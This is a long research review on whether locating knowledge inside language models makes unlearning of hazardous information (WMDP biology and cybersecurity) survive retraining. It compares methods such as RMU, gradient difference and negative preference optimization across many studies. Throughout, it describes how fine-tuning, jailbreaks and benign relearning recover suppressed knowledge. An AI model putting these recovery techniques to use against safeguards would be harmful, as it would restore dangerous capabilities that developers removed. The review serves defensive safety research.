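# Does locating dangerous knowledge inside a language model make unlearning last?

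## What unlearning is and how to test whether it lasts

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. It began as a response to privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand the deletion of their data. A model that has memorized the data doesn't hold it in a separate file that can be deleted. Large language models added a second reason for unlearning, because some of what they learn would help a person make a weapon. These models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and what they learn is stored in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

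A little further training often brings back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. Localization is one proposed remedy. It uses tools from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) to identify the parts of the model that hold a piece of knowledge, and then changes only those parts. Whether this works depends a good deal on what counts as removing the knowledge.

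### Why refusal is not enough

Chat models are trained to refuse many dangerous requests, but this training leaves the dangerous knowledge in their weights. A cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or brief fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can bring it out again. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that removing the knowledge is a stronger safeguard than training the model to refuse, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the weights no longer contain.

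When a developer publishes a model's weights, unlearning has to survive people who are trying to undo it. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, point out that any later user can then reverse the unlearning with minimal fine-tuning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, recommended unlearning to companies that keep their weights private and serve the model over the internet. Such a company can also screen prompts or give vetted virologists a fuller version, but it loses those options once anyone can download the model.

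### Forget sets, retain sets and a missing yardstick

Researchers describe an unlearning task with two datasets. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model must keep. The retain cost is the loss of wanted ability that unlearning causes. It is easy to do well on only one of the two sets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything does very well on the forget set, but such a model is useless.

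The standard for real removal is a filtered model, which developers train from scratch without the unwanted data. Unlearning researchers rarely have one. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the expense of retraining and the difficulty of finding every relevant passage in an enormous training corpus. A filtered model's behavior is also hard to predict. On TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors, they examined a stand-in for a filtered model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. It made up answers to 74% of the questions, as judged by another language model, rather than saying it didn't know.

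Researchers usually test for dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark that Li and colleagues compiled from 3,668 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover information that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, so that the benchmark is not itself a manual. A good unlearning method lowers a model's score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while preserving its general knowledge. Researchers usually check general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects.

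### How the main methods work

Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts some text, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Gradient ascent, the crudest form of unlearning, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. **Gradient difference** does this while also lowering the loss on the retain set. It minimizes the retain loss, multiplied by a coefficient, minus the forget loss. The forget term has no lower bound, because the forget loss can keep rising. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent on its own keeps making full-sized updates to the weights after the model has lost the answer, until the output is gibberish.

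Their replacement, **negative preference optimization**, uses the ratio of a forget-set answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the original model. The loss approaches zero as this ratio falls, so the training updates shrink once the answer has become unlikely. By their analysis, the model collapses exponentially more slowly than under the earlier method.

**Entropy maximization**, in the version of Yuan and colleagues, trains the model to make uncertain predictions on the forget set. Its loss measures how far the model's prediction for each forget-set token is from a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) explains that lowering the right token's probability does not guarantee a more uncertain prediction, because the model may assign a high probability to another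 token.

**RMU** (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), from Li and colleagues, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers. At one chosen layer, the forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a fixed random vector, and the retain loss measures how far the activations on harmless text have drifted from the original model's. RMU updates the weights of only three layers. In Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, it cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which the MMLU average obscures.

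RMU also doesn't fit neatly into either behavioural methods, which train the model's outputs on the forget set without first asking where the knowledge is, or localized ones. It does not train outputs, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as perturbing activations in a localized window of layers, but nobody had traced the weapons knowledge to those layers. Li and colleagues found that training three layers was sufficient and saved memory, and they concede that for this reason RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

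### Two claims for localization

There are two separate arguments for localization. The first is that it limits damage to other knowledge. If knowledge of pathogens occupies a small part of the weights, changing only that part should spare the rest of biology. The second is that it makes unlearning last. If an ordinary method only blocks the model's access to a fact, retraining can restore that access, but a method that erases the fact where it is stored leaves nothing to restore.

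Measuring only the side effects of a localized edit doesn't show whether the knowledge stays away, so durability has to be tested separately. An edit may do little damage to the knowledge the model should keep because it barely changed anything, including the knowledge it was meant to remove, and an edit that badly damages the model may still leave the targeted facts intact.

### The relearning test

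The relearning test trains the unlearned model further and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. The result is hard to interpret when the retraining uses the removed facts themselves, because a model that had never held those facts would learn them too. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an earlier test in which Lynch and colleagues retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter novels and then asked it questions that the novels answer. Counting training steps does not help much because, as Deeb and Roger note, nobody has a baseline for how many steps should distinguish a hidden fact from an absent one.

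Deeb and Roger address this problem by starting from a strict definition of unlearning. If a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights would look the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. (Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.) They approximate this definition with a held-out relearning test. They collect independent facts, so that learning some doesn't help in guessing others. They unlearn all of them, retrain on one portion and measure accuracy on the rest. Any accuracy recovered on the rest must come from information that was still in the weights.

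They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5%, then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. For knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy in every case.

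Harsher unlearning did not fix this. Even when RMU was applied to a set of historical dates strongly enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining. The need to preserve accuracy on the retain set therefore does not explain why the methods fell short.

The 88% figure depends on how recovery is measured. In an invented example, unlearning lowers accuracy on 100 independent facts from 90% to 25%, and retraining on 50 of them raises accuracy on the other 50 to 75%. That is 83% of the original accuracy (75 out of 90) but 77% of the lost points (50 out of 65). The two measures differ more when retraining recovers less. If it recovered nothing, the first would still be 28% and the second would be zero. Researchers must report which measure they use. Deeb and Roger use the first, but they divide by the original model's accuracy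 after the same retraining, so that improvement from practice with the question format is not counted as recovery.

Low recovery also does not prove that the knowledge is gone, though high recovery shows that it was hidden. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. To try to fool their own test, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge in this case, and the result shows that unlearning in the wrong layers can hide knowledge without removing it.

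Deeb and Roger's design works for facts but not for skills, because a skill such as writing code is hard to split into independent pieces. The question format also matters. Hu and colleagues could easily get an RMU model to relearn multiple-choice answers, the format Deeb and Roger use, but not sentence completions.

### Facts that arrive late

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they added random birthdays to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it was still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of the added knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset.

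Unlearning can look more durable than it is when the model learned the knowledge in a late fine-tuning phase. This is a problem because planting facts by fine-tuning is the convenient way to run an unlearning experiment. TOFU does this, and much of the evidence for negative preference optimization and entropy maximization comes from TOFU.

### What brings the knowledge back

The retraining data need not contain any of the forget set. Hu and colleagues unlearned WMDP material from models, then fine-tuned them on general public text about related topics, having checked that the text did not answer the test questions. The model unlearned by gradient ascent then gave answers that a language-model judge scored at 6.2 out of 10 on average, up from 1.27 before the fine-tuning and close to the level before unlearning.

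A toy experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a model on strings of first names that included a particular pair, unlearned the strings, and retrained the model on text that stopped at the first name of the pair. The longest retraining brought the second name back in every trial when the pair had appeared seven times in the original training, but the name never returned when the pair had appeared only once. The researchers think forget losses make each token less likely but leave the associations between tokens intact. They also found unlearning easier to undo when it had trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. LoRA doesn't target the weights where the knowledge is stored, so this result doesn't show whether localization helps, but it does show that changing fewer weights doesn't by itself make unlearning last.

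*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that this kind of recovery happens because the retraining text shares a topic with the forgotten material. An earlier benchmark had ranked retraining datasets by topical closeness, but the datasets differed in size, so some got more training steps. When the number of steps was equal, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared, and on a Harry Potter task even "lorem ipsum" filler restored the forgotten material about as well.

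They then used TOFU to compare how topic and sentence form affect recovery. After enough gradient ascent to suppress some authors' full names, retraining on other facts about the same authors recovered none of the names, but retraining on identically phrased questions about different authors brought them back within a few updates. The unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names. Paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms beforehand prevented this recovery, given enough unlearning steps, and did less damage to the knowledge the model was meant to keep. However, the model learned these facts through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies to the paraphrasing result.

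Xiao and colleagues offered a more general explanation in May 2026. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and computed the directions along which they varied most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along the dominant directions. Retraining reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%, and reversed changes along the minor directions much less.

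In their simplified mathematical model, retraining undoes a share of a change equal to roughly 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where σ² is the variance along the direction of the change, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to undo. Since the dominant directions represent features that many examples share, the account would also explain why loosely related text can revive a fact. It does not identify which layer or weights hold the fact. If the account is right, how long unlearning lasts depends partly on the direction of the change, so locating the fact may not be enough to make unlearning last.

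The remedy Xiao and colleagues derive from this, which removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, has mixed results. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In a held-out relearning test, accuracy climbed back to 54.6% with RMU alone and only slightly less, to 53.9%, with RMU plus the remedy. The remedy helped more when combined with a different activation-based loss and CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. Accuracy after retraining was then 31.6%, against 37.2% for the same combination without the remedy, and adding the remedy barely lowered MMLU accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also report that the rise in accuracy during retraining shrank from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that reduction came from weaker initial unlearning, because before retraining the model with the remedy already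 answered 25.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.2% for the one without it.

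## Unlearning where interpretability finds the fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't help in editing it. ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods for editing facts, edit layers chosen by locating the facts first.

They located facts with causal tracing. In their example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the model's encoding of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. They then rerun the noisy prompt, but copy in the activations from the clean run at one position and a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". A large effect means that those activations carried information about the answer.

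Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers in turn. ROME rewrites part of a single MLP layer, which processes each token's representation separately. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and near zero in most other layers. Some layers were good places to edit whatever the fact was. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

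Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by training the model to give the right answer a low probability. Tracing still explained at most about 3% of the variance in success beyond what the choice of layer explained, even though erasing a fact might depend on its location more than overwriting it does.

They suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. However, they measured only the model's output right after the edit, and an override would pass that test even if the original fact were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger hid birthdays this way when they unlearned them in the wrong half of the model. Causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit to change an answer, but the causal tracing experiment does not show whether editing in the right place makes the change last.

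### Lookup and extraction

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied that the kind of localization matters. They class causal tracing as output tracing, which ranks parts of a model by their effect on its final answer. Their alternative relies on earlier interpretability research that divides factual recall into stages.

Suppose a model reads "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of". Early layers first combine the tokens of the name into one representation. In the next stage, fact lookup, MLP layers add what the model has learned about him, including his sport, to that representation. In the last stage, extraction, later attention and MLP layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

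Guo and colleagues expected output tracing to favor the extraction stage. Extraction parts serve many facts and act directly on the answer, so disturbing one of them changes the output a lot. Lookup is spread over several layers, each with a less direct effect. Their counts for 16 facts support this better for attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing, than for causal tracing itself. Attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and only 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so a preference for extraction may not fully explain why causal tracing did badly in their experiments.

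To find the lookup layers for sports facts, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B, and from layer 2 to layer 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers treated the MLP layers in those ranges as the lookup layers.

Probes need a small set of possible answers, and CounterFact, a dataset of general facts such as which country Paris is in, doesn't have one. The researchers instead used path patching, which corrupts the signal from one part of the model to another and measures the change in the final answer. They first found the parts that affect the answer directly and treated these as the extraction stage. They then corrupted the paths from each MLP layer to those parts and treated the layers with the largest effects as the lookup stage.

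If this account is right, an edit at lookup keeps the athlete's sport out of the representation, so later layers have nothing to extract, however someone words the question. An edit at extraction leaves the sport in the representation, where the model can still reach it by another route. That edit should also be easy to undo, because the parts of the model that do extraction handle many facts, and retraining on a few athletes could repair them for all the others.

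### Editing at the lookup stage

The sports dataset lists 1,567 athletes, each playing one of three sports. In the main task, Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes and trained the model to name one of the two wrong sports for each, while preserving its answers about other athletes and its performance on ordinary text. In other tasks, they replaced the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact questions, or trained the model to answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport.

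The versions of each experiment differed only in which weights the training could change and in tuned settings such as the learning rate. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights. One more baseline trained all the MLP layers, and another trained the whole model.

All the versions did about equally well on the sentence-completion prompt they were trained on, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. In the main task, the model edited at lookup gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other versions.

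Guo and colleagues also tested removing answers without supplying new ones. They trained the model to make "basketball" an unlikely answer for every basketball player, then measured how often it still gave the right sport.

| Weights trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
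| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

After unlearning guided by attribution patching, the model never completed the sentence correctly but still chose the right sport in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers did best. It beat training the whole model by less than 9 points and both output-tracing methods by more than 65.

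### What the relearning test shows

Guo and colleagues then retrained each edited model on the true answers for half the facts and tested it on the other half. In the main task, accuracy on the held-out athletes rose to as much as 63% when causal tracing had chosen the weights to edit, but only to about 20% after editing at lookup. They conclude in the abstract of the ICML 2025 version that editing at lookup resists relearning.

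The recovery figures are plain accuracy on the held-out half, not a share of the original accuracy or of the lost points. Random guessing among the three sports would score about 33%, so 20% is below chance. The retrained model was probably still assigning many athletes the wrong sport it had learned during editing. The low figure therefore partly reflects how well the model retained the replacement answers, and it doesn't mean that a fifth of the knowledge survived.

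The result depends even more on which baseline is used for comparison. In an appendix with results for every baseline, Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random selection as "competitive" with editing at lookup. The experiment is therefore good evidence that choosing weights by output tracing makes unlearning less durable, but much weaker evidence that choosing them by lookup makes it more durable than not localizing at all.

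This was also the only task on which relearning separated the methods. When the researchers had changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, every version recovered completely. Those facts aren't independent, because a model that learns that half of these athletes play basketball can infer the same about the rest. On CounterFact no version recovered more than 7%, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the retraining was too weak to test these edits. The retraining used at most 32 facts, compared with Deeb and Roger's 628.

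The paper also used probes to check whether the edited models still contained the original sport. After edits guided by output tracing, probes could read it from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Their accuracy was lowest after edits at lookup. Part of this difference comes from the design, because activations pass forward through a model and an edit to a late layer cannot change what a probe reads at an earlier one. Still, the result confirms that the sport remained available to extract by another route.

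In Gemma-2-9B, the unrestricted baselines, which trained the whole model or all the MLP layers, again did about as well on the probe test as editing at lookup. Another attack on that model optimized an artificial prompt on half the facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy exceeded 60% after output tracing but stayed under 40% both after editing at lookup and after training the whole model.

Other limitations also call for caution in applying these results to dangerous knowledge. The tasks with relearning results all replaced answers instead of deleting them. Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, a replacement sport still carries some information about the true one, because the two are never the same. Guo and colleagues also identified the lookup layers by hand and left out attention layers, even though some of these affected how the model represented the sport. They tested no hazardous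 knowledge. Their account of recall concerns single attributes of named subjects, and knowing how to grow a pathogen is much more complicated.

### Traces left in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for leftover knowledge in the model's weights. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of vectors stored in its weights, and each vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. For certain vectors, the tokens that gain most all concern one concept. One vector in Llama 2 7B favors "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "wand" and similar tokens. Hong and colleagues collected 285 of these concept vectors from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They kept a vector only if damaging it changed the model's answers about the vector's concept but not about other concepts.

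They then unlearned the concepts with several behavioural methods, including gradient difference and negative preference optimization. The models became much worse at answering questions about the concepts, but the vectors hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means a vector promotes exactly the same 200 tokens as before, every behavioural method scored about 0.96 or higher. Restricting negative preference optimization to the MLP weights that contain the vectors made no real difference. MEMIT changed the vectors more, with scores from 0.59 to 0.81.

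Only a method called Needle cleared the vectors, with scores below 0.03. It adds noise to the concept vector and then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone. Needle is an oracle, a method given privileged information, in this case the vector's location.

The failure of the restricted run is at most weak evidence against localization, because the run trained MLP weights in every layer. It restricted the type of weight but not the location. Needle shows what localization might achieve if the location were known. It changed less than 0.001% of the weights, and with suitable settings it left Llama 2's answers about other concepts largely intact while jailbreaks recovered almost nothing about the target.

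But Hong and colleagues deliberately chose concepts with one clear vector each. Even for these, Needle at its standard settings left the model able to answer some questions about them, probably because other weights also encode the concepts. Jailbreaks don't alter weights, so resisting them is not evidence that the edit would survive retraining.

### Later methods

More recent interpretability-guided methods are mostly designed for goals other than surviving retraining. Some choose which weights to change by tracing a circuit, a subnetwork responsible for a particular behavior. *CLUE* (2025) describes tracing one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then comparing them to separate the neurons that matter to only one set from those that matter to both. This mainly helps limit damage to the knowledge the model should keep.

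*Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to one of TOFU's fictitious authors, and subtracts those features from the activations while the model runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper doesn't claim to delete anything from the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can leave out the subtraction and get the knowledge back without retraining.

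In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) change the model's weights and test on WMDP. They want unlearning to survive quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run. At 4 bits, each weight must take one of 16 levels, so rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning makes. Their method trains five MLP layers selected by circuit tracing, then enlarges the smallest changes so that they survive the rounding.

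In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning with the traced circuit cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 76.3% to 43.0%, and quantization lowered it further to 39.0%. Training five randomly chosen layers instead gave 50.0% before quantization and 47.6% after. Tracing had a modest advantage, but the comparison used only one random selection. Negative preference optimization, which used no localization, did nearly as well as the traced circuit, with 44.3% before quantization and 42.3% after. It is unclear how much general knowledge the model lost, because Sadhu and colleagues report figures that imply MMLU losses of 3.0, 7.5 and 11.5 points for the same setup.

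They did not run a relearning test. A change large enough to survive rounding may still be easy to reverse with further training, and Guo and colleagues' account gives a specific reason to expect this. The tracing method ranks parts of the model by their effect on the final answer, so it is a form of output tracing. Three of the five layers it selected are the last three in the model, whereas Guo and colleagues found the lookup stage for sports facts between layers 2 and 8 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. If the lookup stage for biology knowledge is similarly early, most of that knowledge would still be there for retraining to recover.

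## Experiments in which the storage place is known

When localized unlearning fails, either the researchers changed the wrong weights or the choice of weights doesn't matter much. Experiments on facts a model has already learned can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody can be sure which weights store those facts. Guo and colleagues had good reasons for choosing the layers they edited, but they had no correct answer to check their choice against.

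Researchers can control where a model stores facts by planting new ones. They freeze most of the model and train only a chosen set of weights, the true region, on the new facts. Unlearning in the true region shows how well localization could work if it were perfect, and comparing this with unlearning in other weights shows how much the location contributes.

### True regions and random ones

Hwiyeong Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) adopted this design in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* after existing localization methods did badly in their tests. They used three published methods to rank a model's value vectors, which are stored in its MLP layers. The simplest, Activations, ranks vectors by how strongly the forget set activates them. MemFlex selects vectors that the forget set would change a lot and in a different direction from the retain set. WAGLE weighs each vector's estimated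 contribution to forgetting against the likely damage to other knowledge. They then ran negative preference optimization on the top 10% of vectors from each ranking to remove some of TOFU's fictitious authors. A random 10% gave better average scores than any of the three selections in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, although WAGLE came very close on one of the two measures in Llama.

An unlearning method can look good merely because the researchers stopped it at a convenient moment. To avoid this, they blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, producing a series of models that had forgotten progressively more. For each model they computed extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest. If it needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.7. They then plotted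 retention against forgetting for the whole series and used the area under the curve as the trade-off score (higher is better). They also measured how closely the blend that keeps 95% of the model's general usefulness resembles a filtered model.

For the main experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone, which also gave them a filtered model for comparison. They then picked a random 10% of the value vectors across the whole model and trained only those on the forget set. The models learned the facts about as well this way as when all their weights could change. The researchers then unlearned the facts either in those same vectors or in a different random 10%, and repeated the experiment with five random choices of vectors.

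The researchers tested four unlearning methods: negative preference optimization, RMU, weighted gradient ascent and direct preference optimization. Weighted gradient ascent gives the most weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table gives the trade-off scores.

| Unlearning method | Llama, true region | Llama, random region | OLMo, true region | OLMo, random region |
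|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true region scored better than the random one in four of the eight comparisons, and no gap was larger than 0.007. On the other measure, it scored better in five of eight. Every p-value was above 0.3, so differences this large would often occur even if the choice of region had no effect. A smaller repeat on synthetic personal records, using only negative preference optimization, gave 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one, a difference that chance could also easily produce.

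These unlearning methods never specify what the planted vectors should turn into, so they may not make full use of the information about where the facts are. The researchers therefore tried a more direct kind of training in Llama, which pushed the output of every MLP layer toward the filtered model's output. Training the random region reproduced the filtered model's outputs about as well as training the true region. This is possible because an MLP layer's output is a sum, so changing some of the vectors can cancel what the others contribute.

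The planted vectors stayed frozen in the random-region runs, so whatever the model had stored there about the authors was still there at the end, even if changes elsewhere canceled its effect. By the strict definition that Deeb and Roger use, those runs removed nothing, yet they scored as well as the runs that changed the planted vectors directly. The scores don't show whether the answers would come back, and Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test. Their experiment is good evidence against the claim that localization limits damage to other knowledge, at least for facts planted this way, but it doesn't settle whether localization makes unlearning last.

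Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reached a similar result with a different method. They planted synthetic facts through known sets of weights and tested a localization score, which ranked a weight group that stored the fact above one that didn't about 98% of the time. They then compared unlearning in different places. The storage place was the better choice for only 17 of 36 targets, about what chance would give. A set of added LoRA weights was the better choice for 35 of the 36.

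This resembles what Hase and colleagues found for editing. Qian and colleagues also found that the best weights depend on the unlearning method. When they selected equally large sets of weights for negative preference optimization and its close variant SimNPO, only about 14% of the weights selected for at least one method were selected for both. However, they judged each set at the end of unlearning, by how much the model had forgotten minus the damage to its other abilities. The weights that score best on that measure may not be the best ones for keeping a fact from coming back.

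### LACUNA and the test of what resurfaces

LACUNA, a testbed released in July 2026, adds retraining to the planted-facts design. Its creators invented people with email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers, and trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on these details. Each group of profiles had its own mask, a random 5% of the model's individual weights, and training on those profiles could change only the weights in the mask. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough to be useful.

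Because the masks are known, LACUNA can measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the true region. It scores each weight by how far unlearning moved it or by how far unlearning reversed the change made by planting. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the mask scores higher than one outside it. A method that ignores the location gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. LACUNA scores the weights in several ways and uses each method's best result.

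None of the three existing methods tested did much better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had a precision of 0.515. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a descendant of the fact-editing methods ROME and MEMIT, both had 0.500, although both are supposed to target relevant parts of the model. For comparison, a true-region method ran plain gradient difference but could change only the weights in the mask. This restriction more or less guarantees high precision, which was 0.915.

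The true-region method also had the best results before any retraining. When asked for an email address it was meant to forget, the smaller model got 1.6% of the tokens right after the true-region method, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO. Both methods preserved performance on the retain set. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while the true-region method never lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

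To see what would resurface, LACUNA fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other invented people, whose details the models had memorized and never unlearned. It then prompted each model up to 200 times for each of 100 forgotten profiles and counted the profiles that leaked at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the true-region method leaked least.

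That is the most direct evidence so far that changing the right weights makes unlearning last, but the pattern doesn't hold for all the data. On phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the true-region method even though its precision was still close to chance, so precision was evidently not necessary for passing this test. With MemFlex, which did badly elsewhere, the larger model leaked no phone numbers.

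The test was also fairly weak. It trained only LoRA weights in the last two layers and, unlike a held-out relearning test, used none of the removed facts, so it did not directly reverse whatever suppressed them. A model that passes, whether it was unlearned with the true-region method or SimNPO, might still reveal the removed facts under a stronger attack.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

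Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the true region, whereas LACUNA reports a large one, partly because they measured different things. Both results could be correct, since two models can score equally well on forgetting and retention but respond differently to retraining if unlearning erased a fact in one and canceled its effect in the other by changing other parts of the model.

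This can't be the whole explanation, because LACUNA's true-region method was ahead before the retraining as well. The more serious difference is that Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues kept the unlearning method fixed and changed only the region, while LACUNA changed both. It compares gradient difference inside the mask with SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit without the mask. The reported results, which cover four kinds of data in two models, include no run of gradient difference without the mask and none with a random mask of the same size. Without such runs, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the location, from gradient difference or from changing only 5% of the weights.

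That control would be useful because gradient difference removed most of Deeb and Roger's planted birthdays without localization. If it removes planted email addresses equally well, the mask may have added little to durability, though it might still have reduced the damage to other abilities.

The experiments also differ in how finely they divide the model. Hwiyeong Lee's regions consist of whole value vectors in the MLP layers, while LACUNA's masks pick out single weights, including weights in attention layers. It isn't obvious which arrangement should make a fact easier to cancel by changing weights outside its storage place. LACUNA also tested masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorized the data about as well as with scattered weights, but its unlearning experiments used only scattered weights.

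Finally, the model learned the facts differently in the two experiments. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues taught the forget set in a separate last phase, with the rest of the model frozen. LACUNA continued the model's pretraining on a mix of personal data and neutral text, so the other weights kept learning while the weights inside the mask learned the profiles. The rest of the model may have come to depend on those weights in a way that it couldn't in Lee's experiment, which might make it harder to imitate their removal by changing a random region.

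A fairly simple experiment would resolve most of this. Researchers would use one method to unlearn planted facts in two copies of a model, editing the region that stores the facts in one copy and a random region of equal size in the other. They would then run a held-out relearning test on both. If the facts returned only in the copy edited in the random region, localization would explain why unlearning lasted in the other.

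### Separation instead of location

Knowing where a fact is stored may not help much if the same weights also store knowledge that the model should keep. In Hwiyeong Lee's experiment, the true region was a random set of vectors that had already been trained during pretraining and fine-tuning on the retain set, so it probably held much other knowledge. Changing it could do as much damage as changing any other region.

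*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether this overlap matters. The researchers trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. They applied selective gradient masking, a training method that steers chosen knowledge into a small set of weights, to the biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text. The share of training steps that used masking varied across the models from none to all.

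They then compared the models' final-layer activations on biology text and on other text to check that the method had worked. The activations were further apart when more of the steps had used the masking, and the gap grew most between 40% and 60% of the steps.

Next they unlearned biology in all six models without giving the unlearning methods any information about the masking. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. Weighted gradient ascent, here combined with ordinary training on the retain set, damaged retain-set performance about a quarter as much in the best-separated models as in the normally trained model. RMU gave about the same ratio, but it did very little damage in any model, and one lightly separated model did as well as the best-separated ones. The third method, weight divergence regularization, pushes the weights as far as possible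 from their original values while training on the retain set. It did only about 1.3 times as much damage in the normally trained model as in the best-separated models, and the error ranges overlapped.

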